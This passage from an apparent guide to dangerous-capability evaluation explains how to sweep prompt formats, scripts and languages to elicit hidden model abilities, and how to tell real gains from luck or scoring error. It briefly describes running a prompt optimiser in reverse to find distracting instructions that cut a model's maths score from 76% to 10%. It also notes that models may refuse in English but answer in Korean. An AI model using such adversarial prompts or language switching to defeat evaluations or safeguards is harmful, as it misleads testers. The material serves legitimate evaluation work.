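Several of their requirements would expose an untested format. A report should describe the elicitation in enough detail, include an example question with the model's response, and give results under alternative conditions. It should also state what results, if any, would rule a dangerous ability in or out. A developer that complied would have to show at least one prompt, and readers could then ask about other ways of writing it. But the standard covers how developers report their tests, so a report can fully meet it even if the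 only alternative conditions were different amounts of reasoning.

### Whether wide sweeps deserve the time before release

Evaluators rarely have long with a model before its release. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams working under intense time pressure, which raises the risk of errors. The Network considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Testing unusual formats such as Tamil digits leaves them less time to improve their tools or read the model's answers.

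The case against wide sweeps is strong for most formats, because most formats researchers have tried lowered scores. Translating an English biology test into other languages would also lower the score more often than raise it.

Other settings can matter far more. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, including an older model, less reasoning and no tools, could together cut a score on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. The effects of most of these steps are rough estimates, and even the three measured ones involve a change of model. Still, the comparison suggests that evaluators should give the model proper tools before trying other scripts.

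Evaluators can already fix most of the elicitation failures they know about. A sweep of prompt formats is useful because it can find gains that nobody predicted, such as the one from having a model read code one character at a time. It also needs little expert labour once someone has written the conversions. The model's users speak many languages, and together they will try far more formats than any evaluator could, whether or not the evaluator thinks a sweep is worthwhile.

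Much of the disagreement stems from differences between kinds of test. Testing 200 short questions in 30 formats requires 6,000 answers, which a developer could collect in an afternoon. Running 50 five-hour agent tasks in the same formats would take 7,500 hours, and the results would be noisy because each run gives only one success or failure. A developer could reasonably try many formats on the short questions and only one or two promising ones on the agent tasks.

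It also matters whether testing can continue after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow further tests after a model is public. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards. This makes format tests easier to interpret, because a model that refuses in English but answers in Korean can otherwise appear to know more in Korean.

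If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, part of a wide sweep can wait until after release, because the developer can still add safeguards if the sweep finds something. A developer that publishes the weights can't recall them. A wide sweep before release is therefore most justified for open-weight models that score just below a threshold after the best other elicitation methods, and it may be worth delaying their release by a few days.

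## Designing and running a sweep of formats, scripts and languages

A sweep over a dozen languages and a handful of scripts and layouts can take from a few thousand to nearly a million model calls. The number depends mostly on what the evaluators decide before they start, beginning with the claim they want to test.

### The claim, and where the knowledge came from

A sweep needs a claim specific enough to refute, such as "No format that an ordinary user might try gets the model to 70% on this test." A claim like "The model is weak at this" is too vague. With the specific claim, evaluators know which formats to include and that they need the best score, not the average. They can also work out how large a gain they have to detect and whether the default score is close enough to 70% for a sweep to be worth running.

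Determining which of two models is better needs a different design, in which both are tested on the same set of formats. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single small change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The evaluators then ask who wrote about the subject, for which readers and in what notation. For chess, the obvious candidate is PGN. For a test on repairing old Soviet machine tools, the candidates would be Russian, metric units and the layout of a workshop manual. Evaluators can sometimes check a guess by searching public collections of training text, as Reddy and colleagues did for digits, or by sampling documents from a base model with an empty prompt.

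Evaluators should write down a reason for testing each format and start with the formats that have a good one. They should also test a few that don't, as Llama's unexplained gain on code showed.

### Choosing what to vary

| Factor | Values to try | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, the languages of the subject's literature, the languages of likely users | Whether to translate the instructions, the questions or both |
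| Digit script | 0 to 9, and the digits that go with each language | Let the model answer in any digits |
| Separators | None, commas, spaces, local grouping | State the convention if a number is ambiguous |
| Notation | The specialist notation, ordinary words | One notation may carry more information than another |
| Layout | Plain text, labelled fields, a table, an unfinished document | Keep the order of the information the same |
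| Messages | The whole task in one message, or split over several | Keep the text identical |
| Restating the question | Answer alone, or the question repeated before the answer | Give no hint about the method |
| Type of model | Chat model, base model | Give a base model the beginning of a document instead of an instruction |

Evaluators can combine the first five factors fairly freely. The other three change the conversation, the reply or the model itself, so they are simpler to test afterwards on the few best formats.

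No layout is a safe choice for every model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that no single format was always best.

Temperature hardly needs to be in the table. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), changing the temperature and a related sampling setting moved the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.3 to 1.6 points on two benchmarks. Changing the reasoning settings moved them by up to 4.2 points, so evaluators should hold reasoning settings constant during the search. They should also use one provider throughout. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

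### Checking that the versions match

A program can convert digits and separators, then convert them back and compare the result with the original, but translations need people. One native speaker can translate or correct the items, and a second can answer a sample of them without seeing the English. If the second speaker's answers differ from the key, the translation may be at fault. Someone who reads Croatian would also have caught that the "Croatian" multiplication prompt was partly in Polish.

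*Brittlebench* counted a change as harmless if it left the expected answer the same and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 samples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three people checked 35 samples of the riskier kinds. The crucial information was kept in 99.8% of the judged cases. A hint would also pass this test, so evaluators looking for a format gap have to check that a version adds no information.

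The next step is to test whether the model can read the format. For digits, the model converts about 30 numbers into Hindu-Arabic digits, and for languages it translates ten items back into English. If it fails, the evaluators can drop the format and lose almost nothing. They should judge by the conversions and ignore the model's statements about itself, because GPT-4 apologized mistakenly over Burmese and Thai numerals.

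### The scorer and the refusals

A scorer built for the default format will usually favour it, so the scorer for a sweep has to accept the right answer in any script and language, with or without separators, and with words around it. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, assigns a numerical value to every decimal digit, so a short program can turn ۳۷۳ into 373. Chinese and Roman numerals need their own conversion rules.

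*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how badly a strict scorer can misjudge a model's accuracy. Mehta gave four models the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions. When the instructions demanded a bare JSON object, Microsoft's Phi-4 put a code-block marker in front of it 85.3% of the time. The scorer could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies and measured its accuracy at 0.7%. The scorer could nearly always read Qwen-2.5-72B's replies, and that model's accuracy varied by an average of only 2.4 points across the five sets of instructions. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which would have cut off most of the reasoning that one set of instructions asked for.

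*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring methods using 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, when the option Gemma-2 gave the highest probability was taken as its answer, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer freely and another language model judged it, the standard deviation was about half a point. On mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge.

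Some effects of format remained with the better scorer. People also marked a sample of the replies and found that Gemma-2 answered 24 of 50 difficult science questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. These gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average.

Evaluators should record refusals as missing data, separate from wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 200 questions in one language and gets 112 right. It scores 56% if refusals count as wrong, and 70% of the 160 it answered if they are left out. If it could have answered every refused question correctly, its score would be 76%. Evaluators should report the range from 56% to 76% and compare two formats on the questions the model answered in both.

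### What a sweep costs

Take 12 languages, 6 digit scripts, 4 number styles and 5 layouts, with 200 items and three samples of each answer. The three obvious designs differ enormously in cost:

| Design | Conditions | Calls | Cost at one cent a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 12 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 | 864,000 | $8,640 |
| One factor at a time | 1 + 11 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 24 | 14,400 | $144 |
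| Every pair of values at least once | 72 | 43,200 | $432 |

Checking the translations may cost more than the model calls. Testing eleven languages besides English requires 2,200 translated items, and checking them carefully at five minutes each would take about 183 hours. A program can handle the changes to digits, separators and layouts, so an evaluator with little money should cut back on languages first.

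Changing one factor at a time can't reveal an interaction, in which two changes together do something that neither does alone. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, report that one or two parameters cause most software failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. Software testers have therefore long avoided testing every combination, often by using a pairwise design, in which every pair of values occurs together in at least one test.

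The design here needs at least 72 conditions because there are 12 × 6 = 72 pairs of language and script, and each condition contains only one. In this case 72 are also enough. Number the languages l from 0 to 11 and the scripts s from 0 to 5, run every pair of them once, and choose the rest by this rule:

layout = remainder of (l + s) ÷ 5

number style = remainder of (s + 3l) ÷ 4

Every layout then occurs with every language, script and number style, and every number style occurs with every language and script. Some combinations, such as comma groups in Chinese numerals, may make no sense. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists tools for generating these designs, including ACTS and PICT, and excludes combinations that break a stated constraint.

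The number of conditions needed also depends on how the evaluators divide up the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests with images and text. If they treated script and number style as a single factor with 24 values, covering every pair would take at least 12 × 24 = 288 conditions.

Some evidence suggests that formats interact. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to one set of questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as about 45%, far more than with any single change, and the order of the changes mattered. The changes rarely offset each other. Nobody has shown that gains interact similarly. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that a pairwise design ensures coverage but does not predict how untested combinations will behave.

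With one sample instead of three, the pairwise design takes 14,400 calls, the same number as the one-factor design. But only 12 of its 72 conditions use Hindu-Arabic digits. If the other scripts cut accuracy on arithmetic as heavily as they did for Reddy and colleagues, a helpful language or layout would show up only in those 12.

### Screening, follow-up and stopping

Removing the bad values first is therefore usually better. The evaluators run the 24 one-factor conditions with one sample per item, which takes 4,800 calls. Two scores on 200 items can differ by about 9 points by chance, so they drop only the values that score well over 10 points below the default.

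If 5 languages, 2 scripts, 3 number styles and 4 layouts remain after the first stage, a pairwise design needs 20 conditions, or 12,000 calls with three samples each. The two stages together take 16,800 calls, about 2% of what the full set would need. This approach would miss two changes that each seriously hurt performance alone but improve it together. Models have occasionally done well with unusual pairs of language and script, so evaluators might add back a few discarded values at random.

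A very small test is a poor way to screen prompts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tried three prompts on the American law school admission test. On 77 questions, a small reasoning model scored between 53.2% and 70.1% depending on the prompt. On 1,037 questions from other years, it scored between 61.7% and 63.2% with the same prompts.

When a combination does well, the evaluators return one factor at a time to its default to find out which ones matter. If the best condition uses Korean, commas and a table, this takes three more runs, or 1,800 calls. If the gain remains without the table, the table was irrelevant. If the gain disappears when either Korean or the commas are removed, it depends on the two together.

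Evaluators then test the best three or four formats and the default with stronger elicitation, using full reasoning, tools and perhaps fine-tuning. The default has to get the same effort, or the extra elicitation might explain the gain instead of the format. This is also the time to try separate messages, a restated question and the base model.

The plan should include a stopping rule. It might end the search when a format passes the threshold, when the call budget runs out, or when 20 new formats have raised the best score by less than 2 points. Evaluators who decide as they go can stop early because the result is convenient, or keep searching until a format scores high by chance. The final score then comes from held-out items, which are separate from the 200 in these calculations.

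The record of a sweep should let someone else repeat it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks studies to publish at least the exact template, decoding settings, order of items, number of prompt variants and rule for combining results. The record of a sweep should also include the conversion programs, translations and refusal counts.

### FormatSpread and the search over punctuation

Software can do part of the searching. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, an early tool for estimating how much layout alone can change a score. The tool is now mainly of historical interest, but its method is still useful.

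FormatSpread generates formats from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. A basic field has a label, a separator and a space for the text, as in "Passage: ...". Other rules join fields together, number the options in a list, or exclude layouts that nobody would write. The user supplies the allowed separators, spacing, capitalisation and numbering styles. The wording of the labels never changes, so the meaning stays the same. For example, "Passage: ..." can become "PASSAGE - ..." but not "Text: ...".

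Testing hundreds of formats on every item would be expensive, so FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The method it uses, Thompson sampling, goes as follows:

1. Give each format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, centred on the original format's score.
2. Draw a random value from each distribution and choose the format with the highest.
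3. Test that format on a small batch of new items.
4. Update its distribution with the results, and repeat.

If the original format scores 60%, each format starts with a Beta(7.5, 5) distribution, whose mean is 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. A format that then gets 15 of 20 items right moves to Beta(22.5, 10), with a mean of about 0.69, and is chosen for testing more often. This search soon stops testing weak formats. FormatSpread uses half its budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst.

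With 320 formats and 51,200 tests, this method estimated the difference between the best and worst formats to within 1 point, compared with 4 points for dividing the tests equally among the formats.

Sclar and colleagues call that difference the spread. Over 53 tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. A spread compares the best format with the worst, whereas a format gap compares it with the default. On a task with four stereotype categories to choose from, one prompt scored 4.3%, far below guessing, and removing two colons raised it to 82.6%. That scoring used the probabilities of the possible answers. When scoring matched the written reply instead, apparently the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%.

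They also tested whether a series of small changes leads gradually to a better format. In sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, as it would if the formats were in random order. Each score came from only 250 items, so noise may have hidden some gradual trends. Still, an evaluator adjusting punctuation can't count on partial improvements to lead to the best format, as they might with chess notation. The evaluator also can't assume that the best format for one model will be the best for another. When one format beat another on one model, the same format won on a second model at most about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

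FormatSpread would have missed nearly every large gain described in the earlier sections. It keeps the language, the digits and the division into messages fixed, and Sclar and colleagues used it mainly on classification tasks with worked examples. An evaluator could add scripts and languages to its grammar and use the whole budget to find the best format.

### PromptEval and the distribution of scores

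*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, which estimates the score of every format in a given set from a small fraction of the possible tests. Its central idea comes from the statistics of school examinations. It uses the same formula as Zhang and colleagues' study of languages, with one value for how well the model does with each format and another for the difficulty of each question.

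PromptEval chooses tests so that every template and every question comes up about equally often. It fits the values to the results and predicts the answers it didn't collect. Suppose a template has been tried on 10 of 200 questions, with 7 right, and the fitted model predicts 62% on the other 190. Its estimated score is:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 62% = 62.4%

More elaborate versions also use features of each template, such as its line breaks and colons, so that similar templates inform one another's estimates.

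Polo and colleagues' method accurately estimated scores for 100 prompt templates on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using only as many evaluations as testing two templates normally takes. It estimates the full distribution of scores across templates. The median describes typical use, and Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. A few hundred evaluations were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extremes needed more.

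In the cost example, 14,400 calls would test each of the 1,440 combinations on 10 items. Evaluators could then use PromptEval, with language, script, number style and layout as the features, to choose which combinations to test more thoroughly. Polo and colleagues tried PromptEval only on variations in wording and layout, so how well it would work across languages is unknown.

PromptEval needs fewer evaluations because it assumes that performance varies regularly across formats and questions, but a hidden ability may break that assumption. If one combination does far better than its features predict, testing it on 10 items will barely change its estimate. The formula also assumes that a good template is good for every question. Commas helped GPT-3.5 mainly when a sum had more digits than the numbers being added, and PromptEval would treat that as a small gain across the whole test.

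### GEPA and automatic rewriting

FormatSpread and PromptEval both choose from formats that someone has specified. A prompt optimiser writes new prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that learns from its failures:

1. Start with a simple prompt and run it on a few practice problems.
2. Show a language model the prompt, the replies, the scores and any error messages, and have it write better instructions.
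3. Keep the new prompt if it does better on the same few problems, and score it on a larger validation set.
4. Choose another prompt to improve, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The choice of which prompt to improve next matters a good deal. GEPA keeps prompts that score best on at least one validation problem, discards any that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that score best on more problems. This raised Qwen3 8B's average score on four tasks by 12.4 points. Always improving the current best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, because the search kept returning to one idea.

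Across six tasks, prompts written by GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on held-out problems from 45.2% to 54.9%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0% to 65.2%. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task with Qwen. The prompts it wrote for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points, so effective instructions seem to transfer between models better than effective punctuation choices do.

Most of this gain comes from added help, so it is not a format gap. GEPA expanded one prompt for a document-search system from a single line into a page of advice on what to look for, with examples.

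GEPA also relies on a language model to infer what went wrong by reading the failures, and GPT-4's wrong sums gave little evidence that the tokenizer was at fault. GEPA rewrites the instructions but not the questions, so it would never put commas into a number itself, although it might add an instruction telling the model to do so. If the starting prompt is in English, there is little reason to expect GEPA to try Korean. Evaluators can partly overcome these limits by starting GEPA separately from each of the best formats in a sweep.

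### How much format still moves leading models

*Brittlebench* has some of the best recent figures. Romanou and colleagues tested small changes, such as typing errors, extra quotation marks and line breaks, added remarks and paraphrases, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives, in percentage points, the largest average loss from each group of changes and the largest gain over the unchanged prompt implied by their published ranges.

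| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and spacing in words | −6.5 / 0 | −9.3 / 0 | −9.4 / 0 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | −1.9 / +1.5 | −0.8 / +0.8 | −21.6 / 0 |
| Added remarks | −1.6 / 0 | −4.8 / 0 | −14.8 / +1.8 |
| Paraphrases | −0.4 / +0.1 | −5.7 / 0 | 0 / +3.2 |

The losses are still substantial, and reasoning prevented few of them. With the most harmful word changes, a chain of thought reduced Claude's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile than it would be in normal use. The gains for both commercial models are tiny, and some of each gain is luck because it is the best of several results on the same questions.

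Ku found that GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores on the law school test stayed within 2 points across all three prompts, one of which allowed only the letter of the answer. But both models got about 98% right, so no prompt could have raised their scores much.

Smaller models still gain from trivial formatting changes. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tested diffusion language models on a set of programming problems. Replacing the benchmark's markers around the code with an ordinary code block raised one small model's score from 23.2% to 29.4%. The gain was smaller for larger models, and the largest model scored lower with the code block.

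A sweep of a leading model may still be worthwhile despite these results, because typing errors and stray quotation marks were always unlikely to help. Some leading models did improve where researchers had a reason to expect a gain, as with local questions asked in the local language.

Random changes can also miss large effects that a directed search would find. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA in reverse, looking for instructions that kept the task intact but made the model fail. The search found a prompt containing a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils. That prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%.

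## Telling a real gain from luck, extra help or a scoring error

The more formats an evaluator tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance. A surprising score can also come from extra attempts, extra help, a scorer that favours one format, or answers the model memorised in training. The evaluator has to rule these out before calling the result a hidden ability.

### Luck in picking the best

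Suppose an evaluator tries 50 formats that make no difference at all. The model's true accuracy is 30% in every one, and the evaluator tests each format on its own 100 items. The standard error, or the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

On average, the highest of 50 such scores is about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The best format will therefore score about 30 + 2.25 × 4.6 ≈ 40%, an apparent gain of 10 points that is due entirely to chance.

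Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated exactly how well the best of several random guessers should score. If one guesser has a chance F(k) of getting at most k items right, the best of t independent guessers has a chance F(k)ᵗ of getting at most k right. On 100 questions with two options, the best of 10 guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to average that much.

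They then ran 288 experiments on small models, typically choosing the best of 200 prompts. The best prompt beat random guessing in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

Evaluators normally test every format on the same items, which reduces this kind of luck. If the items happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together, so only variation that the formats don't share can put one ahead. If every pair of formats has scores with a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half, and falls from about 10 points to about 5.

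The size of the reduction depends on how consistently the model answers each question. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions about data tables more consistently than those about whether an argument was valid. A sweep of prompt formats on the argument questions would therefore be more likely to find one that scored well by luck.

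In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and researchers compared the best version's apparent gain with its gain on held-out items. In nine settings, with 8 to 256 items used to choose the best version, the apparent gain was exaggerated by about as much as statistical theory predicts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that a statistical correction can reduce such exaggeration on leaderboards, but models with nearly equal scores remain hard to rank.

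A simpler remedy is to rerun the winning format and the default on held-out items. Luck on the original items doesn't carry over to new ones, so in the example above the winner's score would fall back to about 30%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The held-out items also become less useful if the evaluator keeps reusing them, because trying the second-best format on them after the best one fails, and then the third-best, amounts to a new search.

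### A paired test

Suppose the evaluator runs the winning format and the default on 400 held-out items, with these results:

| | Default right | Default wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New format right** | 228 | 52 |
| **New format wrong** | 20 | 100 |

The default scores 62% and the new format 70%, a gain of 8 points. The two formats gave the same result on 328 items, so only the other 72 can show which is better. If the formats were equally good, each would be expected to win about 36 of them. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

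(52 − 20)² / (52 + 20) = 1,024 / 72 ≈ 14.2

Two equally good formats would produce a split this uneven only about once in 5,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 12 points. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of 400 items would give much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.017).

If the evaluator had instead compared 50 formats with the default on these 400 items, the usual 5% standard would be too lenient. With 50 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. The paired result is well below that threshold, but the unpaired one is above it.

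With 72 disagreements, a gain must be at least 7 points to pass the corrected test. If the evaluator had already chosen the best format using other items, they would be making only one comparison, and 4.5 points would be enough. Choosing the format first therefore makes a real gain easier to detect, and it also removes the luck involved in picking the highest score.

The Bonferroni correction is valid for related comparisons, though stricter than necessary. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) rejects it for such comparisons on the mistaken ground that it assumes independent tests. The paper prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. This method is reasonable for deciding which formats to test further, but a public claim about one format should meet the stricter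 Bonferroni standard. The paper also recommends an exact binomial calculation when there are fewer than about 25 disagreements, because the usual approximation is then unreliable.

Evaluators also have to decide whether their claim is about these 400 questions or about all questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Repeated runs on the same questions can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes. An estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Claims about a model's ability usually require generalized accuracy.

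### More attempts and more help

A real gain on held-out items may still come from extra attempts. GPT-4's multiplication score rose from 63% to 73% when it had three runs instead of one, with no change of format. The default format should get as many attempts as the new one, with the same temperature and the same rule for choosing the final answer. If a sweep counts the problems a model solved in at least one of 50 formats, the fair comparison is the number it solves in at least one of 50 runs in the default format.

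Test software may resend a prompt when it can't read the reply, which gives a format that produces untidy replies extra attempts that are easy to overlook. The evaluator should also run the default format twice and compare the results, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs can vary even at temperature 0. If the two default runs differ on 30 items, a new format that differs from the default on 35 has probably changed very little.

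*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) shows how to separate the benefit of seeing an earlier answer from the benefit of another attempt. When a second model revised a first model's answers to difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 79.3%. But the second model got 76.3% when it solved the questions from scratch, so most of the gain didn't depend on the first model's work. The content of the first answer added 4.5 points compared with a similar prompt that lacked it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

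To check for help within the prompt, the evaluator removes worked examples, hints and room for reasoning one at a time. Suppose the results are:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default, answer only | 62% |
| New format with examples, a hint and room to reason | 74% |
| New format without the examples | 73% |
| New format without the hint | 74% |
| New format without room to reason | 63% |
| Default with room to reason | 73% |

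Here the room to reason accounts for nearly all the gain, and the format accounts for at most one point. Removing one thing at a time can be misleading if two kinds of help serve the same purpose. For example, if the hint and the examples both explain the method, the model may do equally well when only one is removed but badly when both are. The evaluator should therefore also remove all the help at once, and add the same help to the default prompt.

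*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a similar check to explain a loss. A program that split questions into parts usually left out the multiple-choice options when it passed those parts to the model. On 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 189 right when asked directly, 157 through the program, and 186 when the program included the options. The missing options therefore explained most of its loss. Llama 4 Maverick also did worse through the program, but restoring the options didn't help it at all, so its loss apparently had another cause.

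Models that reason before answering may reason for longer in one format than in another, even with the same settings. Comparing reasoning token counts shows whether this happened. If it did, a larger reasoning budget in the default format may produce the same gain.

### Errors in the scoring

Sometimes the answers are equally good in both formats and only the marking differs. Hua and colleagues argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to prompt wording that earlier researchers reported. They found that rigid scoring also made the rankings of models inconsistent across prompt templates. On school science questions, the rankings of four open models under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.30 with rigid scoring, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When a language model judged the written replies, the correlation was 0.92. Replacing the judge with one from another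 company hardly changed the scores.

Their argument doesn't extend to every format effect. On the multiple-choice tests, the switch from option probabilities to written replies changed how the model answered as well as how its answers were marked. The templates varied the instructions and option labels, but not the script or the language. Rigid scoring also can't explain why commas helped GPT-4 add, because a sum with a wrong digit is wrong under any scorer. When people marked replies to 300 questions from six tests, their verdicts matched across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions.

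Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute more of the sensitivity to prompts that don't state the task. They tested a Llama 3.1 base model on multiple-choice questions with ten bare prompts and ten that gave instructions and the permitted answers. Scores averaged 43.6% with the bare prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the fuller ones (standard deviation 0.6). The model's internal activity differed little between the two kinds of prompt until the final layers, which suggests that it could often do the task but failed to give the answer in a usable form.

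Fuller prompts didn't always help, though. On a news-sorting task, all the models did worse with them when the researchers scored the models by probabilities. Still, a default prompt that leaves out the task description is a poor baseline, because any format that includes one will seem to reveal an ability. Evaluators should add the description to the default before measuring a gap.

Language-model judges also make mistakes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same pairs of answers with two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same answer under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other on seven. Evaluators therefore have to keep the judge's prompt constant across formats. The result doesn't refute Hua and colleagues, because the test was small and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking a reply against a known answer.

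A judge's answer key may be correct but incomplete. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a language model checked test questions that other models had written. Among the faulty answer keys it identified for fill-in questions, 316 left out an acceptable answer and only 33 included a wrong one. When it checked the same questions again, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts but about 96% of its passes. Fails were rare, so occasional random errors could account for many of them. Evaluators should therefore have failures marked again, in both formats, before trusting them.

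Simple scoring programs can make worse errors. A faulty text-matching rule once gave Gringras a false difference of 48 percentage points, which someone discovered by reading the replies beside their scores. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes a program that took an answer from the middle of a model's reasoning instead of from its conclusion. Other programs extracted the text of the chosen option when the scorer expected its letter, so a correct reply could count as wrong.

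The paired test makes these errors much easier to find. In the example, the 8-point gain depends on 72 items, or 144 replies, which a person can read in an afternoon. The evaluator should first convert the digits to one script and hide the prompts, so that the reader can't easily tell which format produced which reply. If the reader finds that the default was also right on 10 of the new format's 52 wins, the split becomes 42 to 20. The gain then falls to 5.5 points and is no longer significant after correction for 50 comparisons.

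### Multiple choice and open answers

Removing the options from a multiple-choice test can lower scores a lot. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a group of models that included GPT-5.6 Luna answered 2,576 medical questions with and without options, and accuracy was 31.3 points lower without them. The options also narrowed the lead of each company's larger model over its smaller one, from 13.4 points to 10.1.

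Guessing explains part of the difference. With four options, the usual correction subtracts 25 from the percentage score and divides the result by 0.75, so 80% becomes about 73%. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applied such a correction to 670 problems that models answered either by choosing an option or by computing the result with code. Multiple-choice scores were originally 30 to 45 points higher, depending on the model. Correcting for guessing and accepting computed answers within 20% of the key reduced the gap to 20 to 39 points, and removing problems with defective answer keys reduced it to 12 to 27. Roughly half of the apparent advantage came from guessing and marking.

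Options can also lower a score. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a small model choosing how urgently patients needed care often picked B when the right answer was C, but gave the right answer when it replied in its own words. Shuffling the options raised its multiple-choice accuracy to the level of its free-text answers. The accuracy of two larger models hardly changed. Evaluators can easily run this check, but they should shuffle the options in every format they compare.

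Gringras found that five models scored 85.4% on general-knowledge questions with answer options and 76.2% without them. On questions about common misconceptions, they scored 79.3% with options and 85.0% without. The versions with and without options also had different scorers. Some of the general-knowledge questions made little sense without their options, and excluding three of them reduced the gap in the direct tests from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

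Under the working rule given earlier, multiple choice and open answers are not two formats for the same task. Nobody can add a correct option to an open question without knowing the answer, so including it gives the model information. A higher score with options is therefore not a format gap, though it may still reflect some ability. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models only the options, without the question, and examined their reasoning. The models sometimes relied on superficial clues, but they also recalled facts, spotted inaccurate options and worked out what the question must have been. Those are real skills, but someone who needs the model to produce an answer without options can't use them.

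The distinction matters for evaluators who test a compressed version of an open-weight model to save money. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested models after pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller. A multiple-choice test would have missed most of the damage, because accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. But of the questions that the models had answered correctly both with and without options before pruning, the pruned versions could answer 27.2% only when they saw the options.

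### Memorised test items

A model may have seen the test questions and answers in its training data. If the new format resembles the version it saw, the format may only help it recall an answer. Memorisation can also make a model seem worse in another language than it is, because translating a test it memorised in English may lower its score.

The best check for memorisation is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty and test the model on them in both formats. For arithmetic, a program can draw new numbers. For law or medicine, an expert can change the facts of a case so that the right answer changes. If the gain is 8 points on a published test but close to zero on comparable new items, the model was probably remembering answers. If the gain is about the same on both, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Held-out items from the same published test don't provide this check.

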